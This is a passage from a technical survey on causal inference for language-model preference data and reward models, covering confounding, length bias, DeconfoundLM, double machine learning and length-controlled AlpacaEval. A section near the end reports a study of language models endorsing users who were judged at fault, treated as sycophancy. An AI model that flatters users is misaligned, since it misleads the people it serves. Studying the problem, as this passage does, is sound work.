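Recording expertise would solve the problem in this example. Experts prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and laypeople 30%, whichever kind of prompt they wrote. But this works only because some laypeople wrote technical prompts. If none had, the analyst would have no labels showing how laypeople judge answers to technical prompts, and would have to extrapolate from their labels on plain ones.

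Often nobody has recorded the relevant trait, or even knows what it is. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that established methods for handling changes in the data address only changes in observable variables, and that unobserved variables can bias both the evaluation and the training of a language model. An ordinary dataset offers no test for such variables, but Karlsson and Krijthe, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, show that data from several environments sometimes do. For example, if an assistant is used at several hospitals and there is no hidden confounding, the process that determines who asks what should vary across hospitals independently of the process that determines how users judge the answers. If hospitals with more technical prompts also tend to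 have users who like technical answers more, a hidden trait probably affects both. The test can refute unconfoundedness, but passing it does not prove that there is no confounding.

### Rare combinations and failed identification

In the first of two experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 rated on several qualities. They trained reward models on samples in which they had set the correlation between two factors, then tested the models on data that resembled the training data and on data in which the factors were related differently.

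| Correlation of the two factors in training | Accuracy on unshifted data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation lowered scores by 1.7 points on unshifted data and 6.7 points on shifted data. Someone who tested only on unshifted data would hardly have noticed the problem. Scores were already 4.8 points lower on shifted data when the factors were uncorrelated, so the correlation explains only part of the final 9.8-point gap.

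Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the data can still reveal what people prefer. At a correlation of 0.9, every combination of factors still occurs, so latent positivity holds and the preferences remain identified. But overlap is weak because some combinations are rare. If both factors were binary and each present in half of responses, 95% of responses would have both or neither, and 2.5% would have only the first. A reward model can get 95% of the cases right without learning to tell the factors apart.

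More data would eventually fix weak overlap, and linear regression gives a rough idea of how much more. If two predictors have correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1 / (1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.9 this factor is about 5.3, so the analyst needs about five times as many examples for the same precision. At ρ = 1 it is infinite, and no amount of data is enough. The regression assumes that the predictors' effects are additive. A neural network doesn't have to, so it might need more data.

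The second experiment, on the judges' objectives, used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with two parts. In one, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks, and the labels mark the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the labels mark the less harmful one. The judge's objective is therefore correlated with the type of prompt, much as expertise is in the medical case. Without further information, an analyst can't tell whether an answer to a dangerous request won because the request was dangerous or because the judge had instructions to look for harm.

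Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how strongly the objective correlated with the prompt type and compared three architectures: a basic reward model, a model with a separate output for each objective, and a causally motivated model that added an adversarial penalty to the separate outputs. The penalty discouraged the model's shared representation of the text from carrying information about the objective. As the correlation grew, judgments became harder to predict for unusual combinations, such as a dangerous request judged for helpfulness. The causally motivated model was more robust than the basic one.

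When the alignment is complete, however, the unusual combinations never occur in training, and positivity fails. Any success on them must then come from assumptions built into the architecture, for example that the same features of the text matter to both objectives. That assumption may be reasonable, but it can't be confirmed from the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions in data collection. Here it would be enough to ask some workers to judge the helpfulness of answers to dangerous requests and the harmlessness of answers to ordinary ones.

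### Learning from logs

Companies have far more logged outcomes, such as clicks and votes, than experimental ones. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, investigated what a language model learns from them. (The idea of treating this kind of training as a causal problem is older: *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* proposed it in 2024, with a training objective designed to remove the bias.)

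One of Loghmani's tests used answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a website where people ask about university life and vote on the replies. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer written on a Monday. The voters never saw this phrase, so it can't have influenced them. Any correlation between the phrase and the votes must come from the day itself, other differences between the answers, or chance.

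About 15% of the answers were from a Monday. Loghmani first trained a small language model to imitate the site's answers (supervised fine-tuning), and 13.7% of its outputs then contained the phrase. This is close to the share in the data, as one would expect from imitation. Loghmani then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer labelled as preferred. The share of outputs containing the phrase rose to 21.2%.

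The labels favoured Monday only slightly. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer scored higher 958 times (52%) and lower 887 times (48%). The formula for the optimal policy shows how such a small difference can have a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 958 to 887 correspond to a reward of ln(958/887) ≈ 0.077 for the phrase. Training with a penalty as weak as β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds that an output contains the phrase by e^(0.077/0.1), or about 2.2, which raises the phrase's frequency from 13.7% to 25.5%. This calculation ignores everything else that differs between the answers, but the result is not far from the 21.2% that Loghmani observed.

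The association between Monday and votes could be a coincidence. If Monday had no relation to votes, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten, and somewhat more often because many pairs share an answer. The experiment is convincing evidence that preference training picks up an irrelevant phrase that goes with higher votes, but much weaker evidence that people vote differently on answers from a Monday.

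Loghmani's other test used Upworthy, a news site that showed different headlines for the same story to random groups of readers. These A/B tests show which headline caused more clicks. Loghmani trained one reward model on pairs of headlines from the same test. For another, Loghmani imitated ordinary logs by keeping only one random headline, with its click rate, from each test in the training set. In predicting the winners of held-out A/B tests, the model trained on pairs reached an AUC of 0.82 and the one trained on the imitation logs reached 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

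Logs contain a good deal of useful information about what makes a headline work. The imitation logs contained only about 26% as many headlines, so the gap of 0.08 doesn't measure confounding alone. The gap stayed about the same for larger language models, so scale didn't make up for the difference in the data.

This kind of confounding is easy to miss because held-out data from the same logs contains it too. Loghmani had to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in the reward model (regularisation). The usual method, picking the strength that predicts best on a held-out part of the same data, gave 18,000, but 50,000 worked best on the A/B tests. Click rates on Upworthy varied from month to month, and a model can predict clicks in the logs by picking up traces of the month in a headline. This also helps on the held-out logs, which cover the same months, but not in choosing between two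 headlines for one story. At 50,000, the model's predictions followed the monthly averages less closely. But finding that setting took experimental data, which a company with only logs doesn't have.

### Instruments

Loghmani's proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, relies on an instrumental variable. An instrument is a variable that changes the exposure, affects the outcome only through the exposure, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. The variation it produces in the exposure is close to random assignment, even though no one ran an experiment.

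Frauen and colleagues describe a language-model router that sends hard queries to a large model and easy ones to a small model. The large model may look worse in the logs because it gets the harder queries. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp suggests using rate limits as an instrument. When too many requests arrive, the provider refuses some of them and the router falls back on another model, regardless of how hard the query is.

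Suppose that 60% of queries normally go to the large model and 78% of all queries succeed, and that during rate limits these figures are 20% and 74%. (The numbers are invented.) The limit moved 40% of queries to the small model and lowered the success rate by 4 points. If it affected success only by moving queries, then using the large model raises the success rate of those queries by 4 / 0.40 = 10 points. In general, the estimate is

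(change in the outcome when the instrument changes) / (change in the exposure when the instrument changes)

With rate limits as an instrument, the analyst doesn't need to measure question difficulty. But rate limits happen at busy times, and the estimate is wrong if users ask harder questions then or if the service also becomes slow. As with unconfoundedness, the analyst usually can't tell from the data whether an instrument is valid.

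DeconfoundLM uses an instrument in an unusual place. Loghmani assumes that a logged outcome is a sum,

y = g(text and other features) + h(confounders) + noise

and gives the example of Airbnb listings. A low price attracts bookings, and cheap listings tend to have words such as "affordable" in their titles. DeconfoundLM first estimates h, the contribution of price, then subtracts it from y and trains the reward model on what remains. The instrument serves to estimate the effect of the confounder on the outcome, whereas economists would normally use one to estimate the effect they care about. Loghmani notes that other methods, such as double machine learning, could take its place.

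Unlike this approach, methods that require the reward to ignore the confounder altogether suit cases in which the confounder shouldn't matter to the outcome, but price does affect bookings. However, the sum in the formula is a strong assumption. If "affordable" attracts guests to a cheap room and puts them off an expensive one, price has no separate contribution to subtract. Loghmani also assumes that the noise is unrelated to everything measured, and therefore that there are no hidden confounders of the text's own effect.

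### The entangled simulation

Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM on real sports articles with artificial engagement scores. The score for an article is

y = s + 0.1p + noise

where s is the sentiment of its headline and p is its popularity. The aim is to train a policy that writes positive headlines, since s has a coefficient of 1. In the simpler of two scenarios, p depends only on which teams the headline mentions: it goes up by 1 for a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team and 3 for an East Coast team, plus noise. In the entangled scenario, sentiment also enters into popularity:

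p = (team points) − 10.5s + noise

Loghmani's explanation is that sad events may attract a larger audience. Substituting p into the formula for y gives

y = s + 0.1 × (team points) − 1.05s + noise = −0.05s + 0.1 × (team points) + noise

If team points are unrelated to sentiment, the coefficient on sentiment in the logs is thus 1 − 1.05 = −0.05. Positive headlines score very slightly lower, although the coefficient Loghmani wants to recover is 1.

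The results for the entangled scenario match this calculation. Before reinforcement learning, headlines had a mean sentiment of 0.48, and 613 of 3,000 mentioned an East Coast team.

| What the reward model learned from | Correlation of its reward with sentiment | Mean sentiment of the policy's headlines | Headlines with an East Coast team, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.80 | 0.88 | 466 |
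| Engagement score | −0.06 | 0.49 | 1,119 |
| Engagement score, with popularity added to the text | −0.31 | 0.49 | 845 |
| Engagement score, with popularity added to the last layer | −0.36 | 0.52 | 808 |
| Engagement score after DeconfoundLM's correction | 0.80 | 0.85 | 490 |

Training on the raw score taught the policy to mention East Coast teams but barely improved sentiment. DeconfoundLM came close to matching the result of training on true sentiment. A later version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that DeconfoundLM's objective score was over 16% higher than that of other methods, including ODIN, which separates length from quality in a reward model.

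Giving the reward model the popularity figure did surprisingly little, even though a linear regression of y on s and p would recover the coefficient of 1 exactly, given enough data. The likely explanation is weak overlap. Popularity is largely −10.5 times sentiment, so the two vary together except for the effects of the teams and the noise. A network trained for a single pass over the data may rely on the popularity figure, which it receives as a number, instead of learning to detect sentiment in text. In the simpler scenario, where popularity and sentiment are independent, the same two methods raised sentiment to 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 for DeconfoundLM.

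Loghmani does not say which variable served as the instrument. An instrument here has to affect popularity, be unrelated to sentiment and influence the score only through popularity. The team's region is the obvious candidate in this simulation. Each step from no team to West, Central and East adds 1 to popularity (p) and 0.1 to the score (y), so the estimated coefficient for popularity is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, which is correct. Subtracting 0.1p from y leaves sentiment plus noise.

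This works only if region and sentiment are unrelated, and the large coefficient of −10.5 makes the estimate sensitive to small violations. Suppose headline sentiment rises by 0.05 with each step east. Each step then changes p by 1 − 0.525 = 0.475 and y by 0.05 + 0.0475 = 0.0975, so the estimated ratio is 0.205 instead of 0.1. After subtracting 0.205p, the coefficient on sentiment would be about 2.1, and the corrected reward would penalise East Coast teams. The strong results in the table suggest that nothing like this happened in the simulation, but it easily could in real data. A team's name might also attract clicks directly, which would also make region an invalid instrument.

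Popularity is a confounder in Loghmani's story about sad events, because the event determines both the mood of the headline and the size of the audience. Rewriting the headline in a happier tone would then leave popularity unchanged and raise the score by the full coefficient of 1. But the simulation has no variable for the event and computes popularity from the headline's own sentiment and team names. In the equations as written, popularity is therefore a mediator, and a happier headline reduces it. The total effect of sentiment is then −0.05, and the 1 that DeconfoundLM recovers is only the direct effect.

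The trained policies rank in opposite orders under the two readings. If popularity belongs to the event, DeconfoundLM's headlines are much better, because their mean sentiment is 0.85 rather than 0.49. If the equations are literally true, the policy trained on raw scores would get an expected engagement of about 0.12 and DeconfoundLM's about 0.04, calculated from the sentiment and team counts in the table and the corresponding counts for the other regions. Loghmani judges the policies by sentiment, which is right under the first reading.

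Loghmani acknowledges that monthly changes in click rates in Upworthy's logs may come partly from changes in the editorial staff. If better editors arrived in March and wrote better headlines, subtracting the monthly average would remove some of the effect of good writing, which is what the reward model was supposed to learn.

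## Adjusting for features that can be measured

Subtracting a monthly average from click rates is a simple form of adjustment. Analysts have several other ways to compare responses that differ in one attribute but agree on a list of recorded features (covariates). All of them require the list to satisfy the back-door criterion. They differ in how they make the comparison, and sometimes in which responses they average over.

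In an invented example, a reward model has scored 1,000 responses, and an analyst wants to know whether Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) raises the score. Answers to technical prompts use Markdown more often and would score higher even without it, so the type of prompt is a confounder.

| Kind of prompt | Formatted responses | Plain responses | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
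| Technical | 540, average score 5 | 60, average score 3 | 2 |
| Casual | 200, average score 1 | 200, average score 1 | 0 |

Formatted responses average 3.92 and plain ones 1.46, so the naive difference is 2.46.

**Stratification** takes the difference within each kind of prompt and averages the two differences, weighting each by its share of the responses, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. This applies the back-door formula directly. It becomes impractical with many covariates because twenty yes-or-no covariates define about a million strata, most of them empty.

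**Regression** fits a formula such as

score = a + τ · (formatted) + b · (technical) + error

and reads off τ. It can handle many covariates because it assumes that each one adds a fixed amount. On these data it gives τ = 0.70. The formula allows only one effect of formatting, and least squares gives more weight to groups in which formatted and plain responses are evenly balanced. Casual prompts therefore supply 65% of the weight, although they are only 40% of the data. Letting the effect vary with the kind of prompt would bring the average back to 1.2.

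**Matching** pairs each formatted response with a plain response to the same kind of prompt and averages the differences. The result, 1.46, is the average effect among the formatted responses. Each of the 60 plain technical responses has to be matched nine times.

**Propensity weighting** starts from the propensity score, the probability that a response is formatted given its covariates. Here it is 0.9 for technical prompts and 0.5 for casual ones. Each response is weighted by one over the probability of the format it has, so a formatted technical response counts 1.11 times and a plain technical one 10 times. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of prompts as the whole dataset, and the difference between their averages is 3.4 − 2.2 = 1.2. But the 60 plain technical responses now carry 60% of the weight in the plain average, so a few unusual scores among them could change the result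 considerably.

All four methods used the same data and adjustment set, so an analyst who reports "the adjusted effect of formatting" should state which population the effect is averaged over.

### Double machine learning

In practice the covariates may include the whole text of a conversation, and nobody knows what formula connects them to the score. Double machine learning lets flexible prediction models find the connection. For an attribute W, a score R and covariates X, it works as follows:

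1. Divide the responses into several parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts to predict R from X, then use it to predict the scores in the part left out.
2. Do the same for W, predicting from X how likely each response is to have the attribute.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values. This leaves the residuals R̃ and W̃, the parts of the score and the attribute that the covariates do not predict.
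4. Regress R̃ on W̃. With one attribute, the estimate is τ̂ = Σ W̃R̃ / Σ W̃².

In the formatting example, a formatted technical response has W̃ = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and R̃ = 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, and a plain one has W̃ = −0.9 and R̃ = −1.8. Casual responses have R̃ = 0. The sum of W̃R̃ is 108 and the sum of W̃² is 154, so the estimate is 108/154 ≈ 0.70. This matches the ordinary regression estimate because the last step also assumes that the effect is the same for all prompts.

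Leaving out one part at a time (cross-fitting) matters because a flexible model can memorise its training data, which would shrink the residuals and distort the estimate. The method also tolerates imperfect predictions, since its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each error is about 0.1 on a suitable scale, the bias is of the order of 0.01. Fokoué gives the formal condition that the product must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. Each model's error can therefore shrink more slowly than 1/√n, and the usual confidence intervals still hold.

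Fokoué tested this on simulated data with a true effect of 0.5 and a single confounder with nonlinear effects. A naive regression was off by about 0.31 at every sample size from 100 to 1,600, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Double machine learning had a bias below 0.002, and its intervals approached 95% coverage. If the confounder and the noise have a variance of 1, leaving the confounder out produces an error of about 0.31. The comparison is therefore better evidence for adjusting for the confounder than for choosing double machine learning over a regression that includes it.

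Frauen and colleagues classify double machine learning as a method for estimating causal effects, not for identifying them. If adjusting for the covariates leaves a back-door path open, double machine learning cannot close it.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known adjustment for length belongs to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test answers each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that this answer is better than one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The average probability is the win rate. Developers found that they could raise it by making their models more verbose, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

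P(m beats b on x) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(d_x / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model under test, b the baseline and x the instruction. The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the same for every instruction. In the length term, d_x is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m measures how much the judge's verdicts on this model vary with length. Because tanh levels off (it is 0.76 at 1 and 0.96 at 2), each further increase in length adds less. In the instruction term, γ_x represents how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b lets that difficulty affect some models more than others. Dubois and colleagues estimated γ_x once from all the models together, then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

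The length-controlled win rate is what the formula predicts when the two answers are equally long. The length term is then zero, leaving

100 × average over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

For example, if θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, φ_m = 0.8 and the instruction term is ignored, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted 53% chance of winning. At equal length, its predicted chance is 38%.

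Dubois and colleagues have in mind a causal graph in which the choice of model affects the verdict both through length, which is a mediator, and through everything else about the answer. The ordinary win rate reflects the total effect of replacing the baseline with the new model, while the length-controlled win rate estimates a controlled direct effect, the effect of the replacement with the length difference held at zero. Later users have sometimes described the same calculation differently. For example, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) call length a confounding factor rather than a mediator in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, which evaluates personalised assistants using a version of the calculation that omits the instruction term.

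To estimate a direct effect, the regression has to account for the common causes of length and the verdict, and of the model and the verdict, which is hard to do. A model may write longer answers on its strongest subjects, and win there because those answers are better. The length coefficient φ_m will then include some of the benefit of those strengths, and setting the length term to zero removes that benefit. The instruction term reduces this problem only to the extent that a single difficulty scale, shared by all models, captures each model's strengths.

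The regression also needs the length difference to vary. If a model's answers exceeded the baseline's by at least three standard deviations on every instruction, tanh would always be above 0.99, so the length term would be nearly constant and the data could not separate it from the model term. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on φ_m for a different reason. A developer might deliberately shorten answers wherever the model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the failures to length. When an effect could belong to either term, the penalty favors assigning it to the model term. A model that is always verbose might therefore keep part of the advantage it gets from length.

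To see how easily developers could still manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

Each cell below gives the ordinary win rate, then the length-controlled one.

| Model | Concise answers | Standard answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
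| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The gap between concise and detailed answers fell from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. Judging from the table alone, the regression may have corrected too little for Claude, or the instruction to give detail may have made Claude's answers more informative, which is an improvement that a direct effect is supposed to include.

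Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on website visitors' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07 for the difference). This is some evidence that length affected the judge's choices more than the voters', but not that the adjusted score measures quality alone, because voters may like length too. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that were better at choosing a concise good answer over a verbose bad one tended to produce policies whose win rate rose more when length control was switched on. This is again a correlation, because reward models differ in many other ways.

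### Style control and discovered features

The AlpacaEval regression dates from 2024, and both the judge and the models in it are old. Leaderboards with style control use the same idea with more features. They typically add style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( θ_A − θ_B + Σ_k β_k · (s_k(A) − s_k(B)) )

where s_k might be the length of a response or its number of headings, list items or bold phrases. The leaderboard ranks models by θ, which is again an estimate of a direct effect, this time with all the listed features held equal. If good organisation is part of what makes an answer useful, and headings are how a model organises it, then the ranking leaves out some of that usefulness.

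Another option is to report length next to the score without adjusting for it. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark with one set of difficult prompts and one of creative writing tasks, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Averaged over these two sets and a test of instruction following, one version of the model GLM-4.7-Flash scored 60.3 with 7,199 tokens per response, and another scored 60.0 with 4,904. A reader can see that the second version scores nearly as high with responses about a third shorter, without assuming a causal graph. But if GPT-4.1 favours long answers, that preference still affects both scores.

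Style control covers only the features that someone thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for the features automatically. They take the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses in each pair and train a sparse autoencoder to express it in terms of 32 features, of which about four are active for any given pair. A language model then describes each feature in words. Finally, they run a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as a control:

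P(A preferred) = σ( α + β · z + γ · (words in A − words in B) )

where z is the value of the feature. The results below are changes in win rate at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
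| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice without first asking for clarification | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't be sure these features cause the preferences. One reason is that each regression controls for length but not for the other 31 features. Refusals probably contain few headings and lists, for instance, so their 31-point penalty may partly reflect the preference for Markdown. Features may also be missing from the list. On average, the discovered features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so about a third of the predictable preference depends on other properties of the text. Correctness is probably one of them. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively right answers because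 text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

Omitting a covariate from an adjustment can reverse the sign of the correlation that remains. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correction left all four of the state-of-the-art reward models they tested with a negative correlation, which for three of them was further from zero than the original. The curve mixed the relationship between reward and length across prompts, which call for answers of different lengths, with the relationship among answers to the same prompt. Only the second matters when a policy chooses among possible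 answers.

### When length and quality never come apart

Sometimes an analyst knows what to adjust for, but the data contain almost no cases that would allow it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make the work excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. Practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between responses of different levels and preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. The higher-level response was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, which leaves very few cases for separating the effect of level from that of length.

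Length and intended quality therefore disagreed in only about 11 comparisons. If we code each as a yes-or-no variable, their correlation is about 0.99. By the variance formula for correlated predictors, a regression would need about 36 times as many comparisons to give equally precise estimates as it would if the two were uncorrelated. Matching would have to rely on those 11 comparisons.

Lawyers chose the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest, with no clear trend in between. This looks like evidence that length hardly mattered.

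A follow-up experiment had a different result. Yang and colleagues kept the excellent response from each pair and generated a new version of the weaker one, long enough to reverse the gap in length. If the excellent response had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers compared 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent response 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards. The lawyers may have been influenced by which response was longer, and much less by how much longer it was.

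To divide the original advantage between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues used a simple model in which reversing the gap reverses the contribution of length, L, and leaves the remaining contribution, Q, unchanged:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%.

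Even so, Yang and colleagues say that they have not identified length bias. A model writing 1,400 words instead of 600 may add useful analysis, and lawyers who prefer the result may be responding to that analysis. Generating a new text and selecting it for its word count can also change its quality in other ways. If the new versions were better than the old, Q fell between the two rounds, and the calculation wrongly attributes that fall to length.

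The separation is impossible for a simpler reason in a study of social bias in reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compares the scores of sentences that differ in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she" or "they". It reports that the swap changes length by a constant, so length can't be separated from the pronoun. The constant is zero when length is counted in tokens, so length is unlikely to explain the scores, but a regression on these sentences also has no variation in length from which to estimate its effect.

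Where length did vary, Ghazaryan and Dönmez adjusted for it in two ways. One of their tests compares a stereotyped sentence that fits its context with an irrelevant sentence, and the irrelevant sentences are shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4. They regressed the outcome on the difference in length and used the predicted outcome at equal length, much as AlpacaEval does. They also replaced the irrelevant sentences with others matched for length. Neither adjustment changed the direction of the preference for any of the five models they studied in detail.

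The pronoun test has a more awkward confounder, which is verb agreement. In 34 of 240 pairs, changing the pronoun to "they" also changes "was" to "were". The reward model Skywork-8B scored "they" above "she" in 76% of these pairs and in 54% of the rest, so the comparison partly measures the effect of the verb. Because the verb changes in only some pairs, the analyst can at least examine the two groups separately.

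### Length and sycophancy

Adjustment is easier to justify when the covariates precede the response. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. A language model labelled each response as endorsing the poster or not, and Lamparth and colleagues treat endorsement as sycophancy. After they controlled for the model and the prompt, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0).

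Controlling for the model removes the association that would arise if some models were generally both terse and flattering. Controlling for the prompt does the same for posts that tend to attract short, sympathetic replies. Neither control establishes the direction of causation behind the remaining association. Endorsing the poster could shorten a response, since criticism may need more explanation than agreement does. Brevity could also lead to endorsement, since a model that has begun a brief reply may have no room for objections. Or the labelling model may be more likely to notice criticism in a long response, in which case part of the association comes from the measurement.

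Lamparth and colleagues also asked the models separately for a simple verdict on each post. Responses from models that sided with the poster in these verdicts were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval (−30.3 to 0.3) just includes zero. Length therefore seems to be related to how a response treats the poster in writing, and much less to the model's verdict when it has to choose. The regression gives developers a reason to check whether a penalty on length would favour flattering answers simply because they are short, but it does not establish that this would happen.

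### Badly measured quality

Quality is usually the covariate that an analyst most wants to hold fixed, and the hardest to measure. In Fokoué's simulation of hidden user engagement, length had no effect on human preference but got a weight of about 0.53 because content was measured with noise. Fokoué reports that double machine learning corrects this weight to about zero.

A short calculation shows that it can't do so while engagement remains hidden. Write U for engagement and suppose that

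content C = U + noise, length L = U + noise, measured content Ĉ = C + noise, preference H = 2C + noise

where U and every noise term are independent with variance 1. Then L has variance 2 and Ĉ has variance 3. The covariances are 1 between L and Ĉ, 2 between H and L, and 4 between H and Ĉ.

To estimate the effect of length, double machine learning predicts L and H from the covariate Ĉ. The best predictions are Ĉ/3 and 4Ĉ/3, respectively. The residual of L has variance 2 − 1/3 = 5/3, and its covariance with the residual of H is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. The estimated effect is therefore (2/3) / (5/3) = 0.4, although the true effect is zero. An ordinary regression also gives 0.4, because every relationship in the example is linear and flexible models don't improve the predictions. Fokoué's 0.53 implies somewhat different variances. If the analyst could observe U and added it as a covariate, both methods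 would correctly give zero.

Fokoué's procedure gives length a weight of zero for a different reason. It removes the influence of length from measured content and from preference, then regresses the preference residual on the content residual. This estimates the weight of measured content, which is 1.2 with the variances above. The resulting reward model has no length term, so the zero weight is assumed, not estimated. The assumption is true in the simulation because Fokoué made preference independent of length, but the procedure would also give length a weight of zero if people preferred longer answers.

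The false weight grows with the noise in Ĉ and approaches 1 as Ĉ becomes useless.

### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden confounder can still work out how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Frauen and colleagues recommend such sensitivity analyses for preference data when the standard assumptions are doubtful. In the simplest version, the hidden confounder is a yes-or-no feature that adds a fixed amount to the outcome. The bias is then

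(effect of the hidden feature on the outcome) × (difference in its frequency between the groups, after adjustment)

Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter. Dividing a response into separate sections could explain this difference if it adds 400 characters and also leads the model to consider the other people in the story. To account for the whole difference, responses with this structure would have to be 31 percentage points less common among endorsing responses, after controlling for model and prompt. A gap of 27 points would account for the 108.9 characters at the end of the confidence interval nearest zero. Reading a sample of the responses could settle whether such a gap is plausible.

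Analysts often judge whether a hidden feature could plausibly explain a result by comparing it with a covariate they measured. If leaving the prompt out of the regression changes the estimate by only 20 characters, a hidden feature would have to matter about six times as much as the prompt to explain the result. The comparison is informative only if the measured covariates include some important ones.

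Similarly, an analyst who suspects that the content measure Ĉ is noisy can subtract an assumed noise variance from the variance of Ĉ before computing the weight of length in the calculation above.

| Assumed variance of the noise in measured content | Estimated weight of length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 (the true value) | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 |

The sign of the length effect depends on how much noise the analyst assumes is in the content scores, so these data alone can't show whether people like or dislike length. The analyst can estimate the noise instead of assuming it by having two independent judges score the content of the same answers and measuring how much they disagree.

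Partial identification estimates the range of effects that the data allow under as few assumptions as possible. Suppose that half of a product's answers are formatted, and that users approve of 60% of the formatted answers and 40% of the plain ones. If every answer had been formatted, the half that already were would still have 60% approval, and approval of the others could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Overall approval would then be between 30% and 80%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 20% and 70% if every answer had been plain. The average effect of formatting is therefore between −40 and +60 points. If the analyst assumes that formatting never turns approval into disapproval, the range narrows to between 0 and +60 points.

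## Using learned representations of text for adjustment

Stratification, matching and double machine learning all need a list of covariates, and often nobody can write a complete one. An analyst may suspect that formatted answers also differ from plain ones in subject, tone and thoroughness, but be unable to name every difference. Because the text contains all of these differences, one option is to convert it into numbers and adjust for those. The numbers can be an embedding, which is a vector of a few hundred values that a language model computes to summarise a text, or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

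The attribute is usually a property of the text being adjusted for. Whether an answer uses Markdown depends only on its text, so the propensity score given the whole text is 0 or 1. Overlap fails because no formatted answer has a plain counterpart with the same text. In double machine learning, the residual W̃ is then zero for every response, and the formula for the effect divides by zero.

An embedding leaves out some of the text, but a good one may not leave out enough. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on the overlap that remains. If B is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in predicting the attribute from the representation, then for any margin α below one half,

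share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α ≤ B / α

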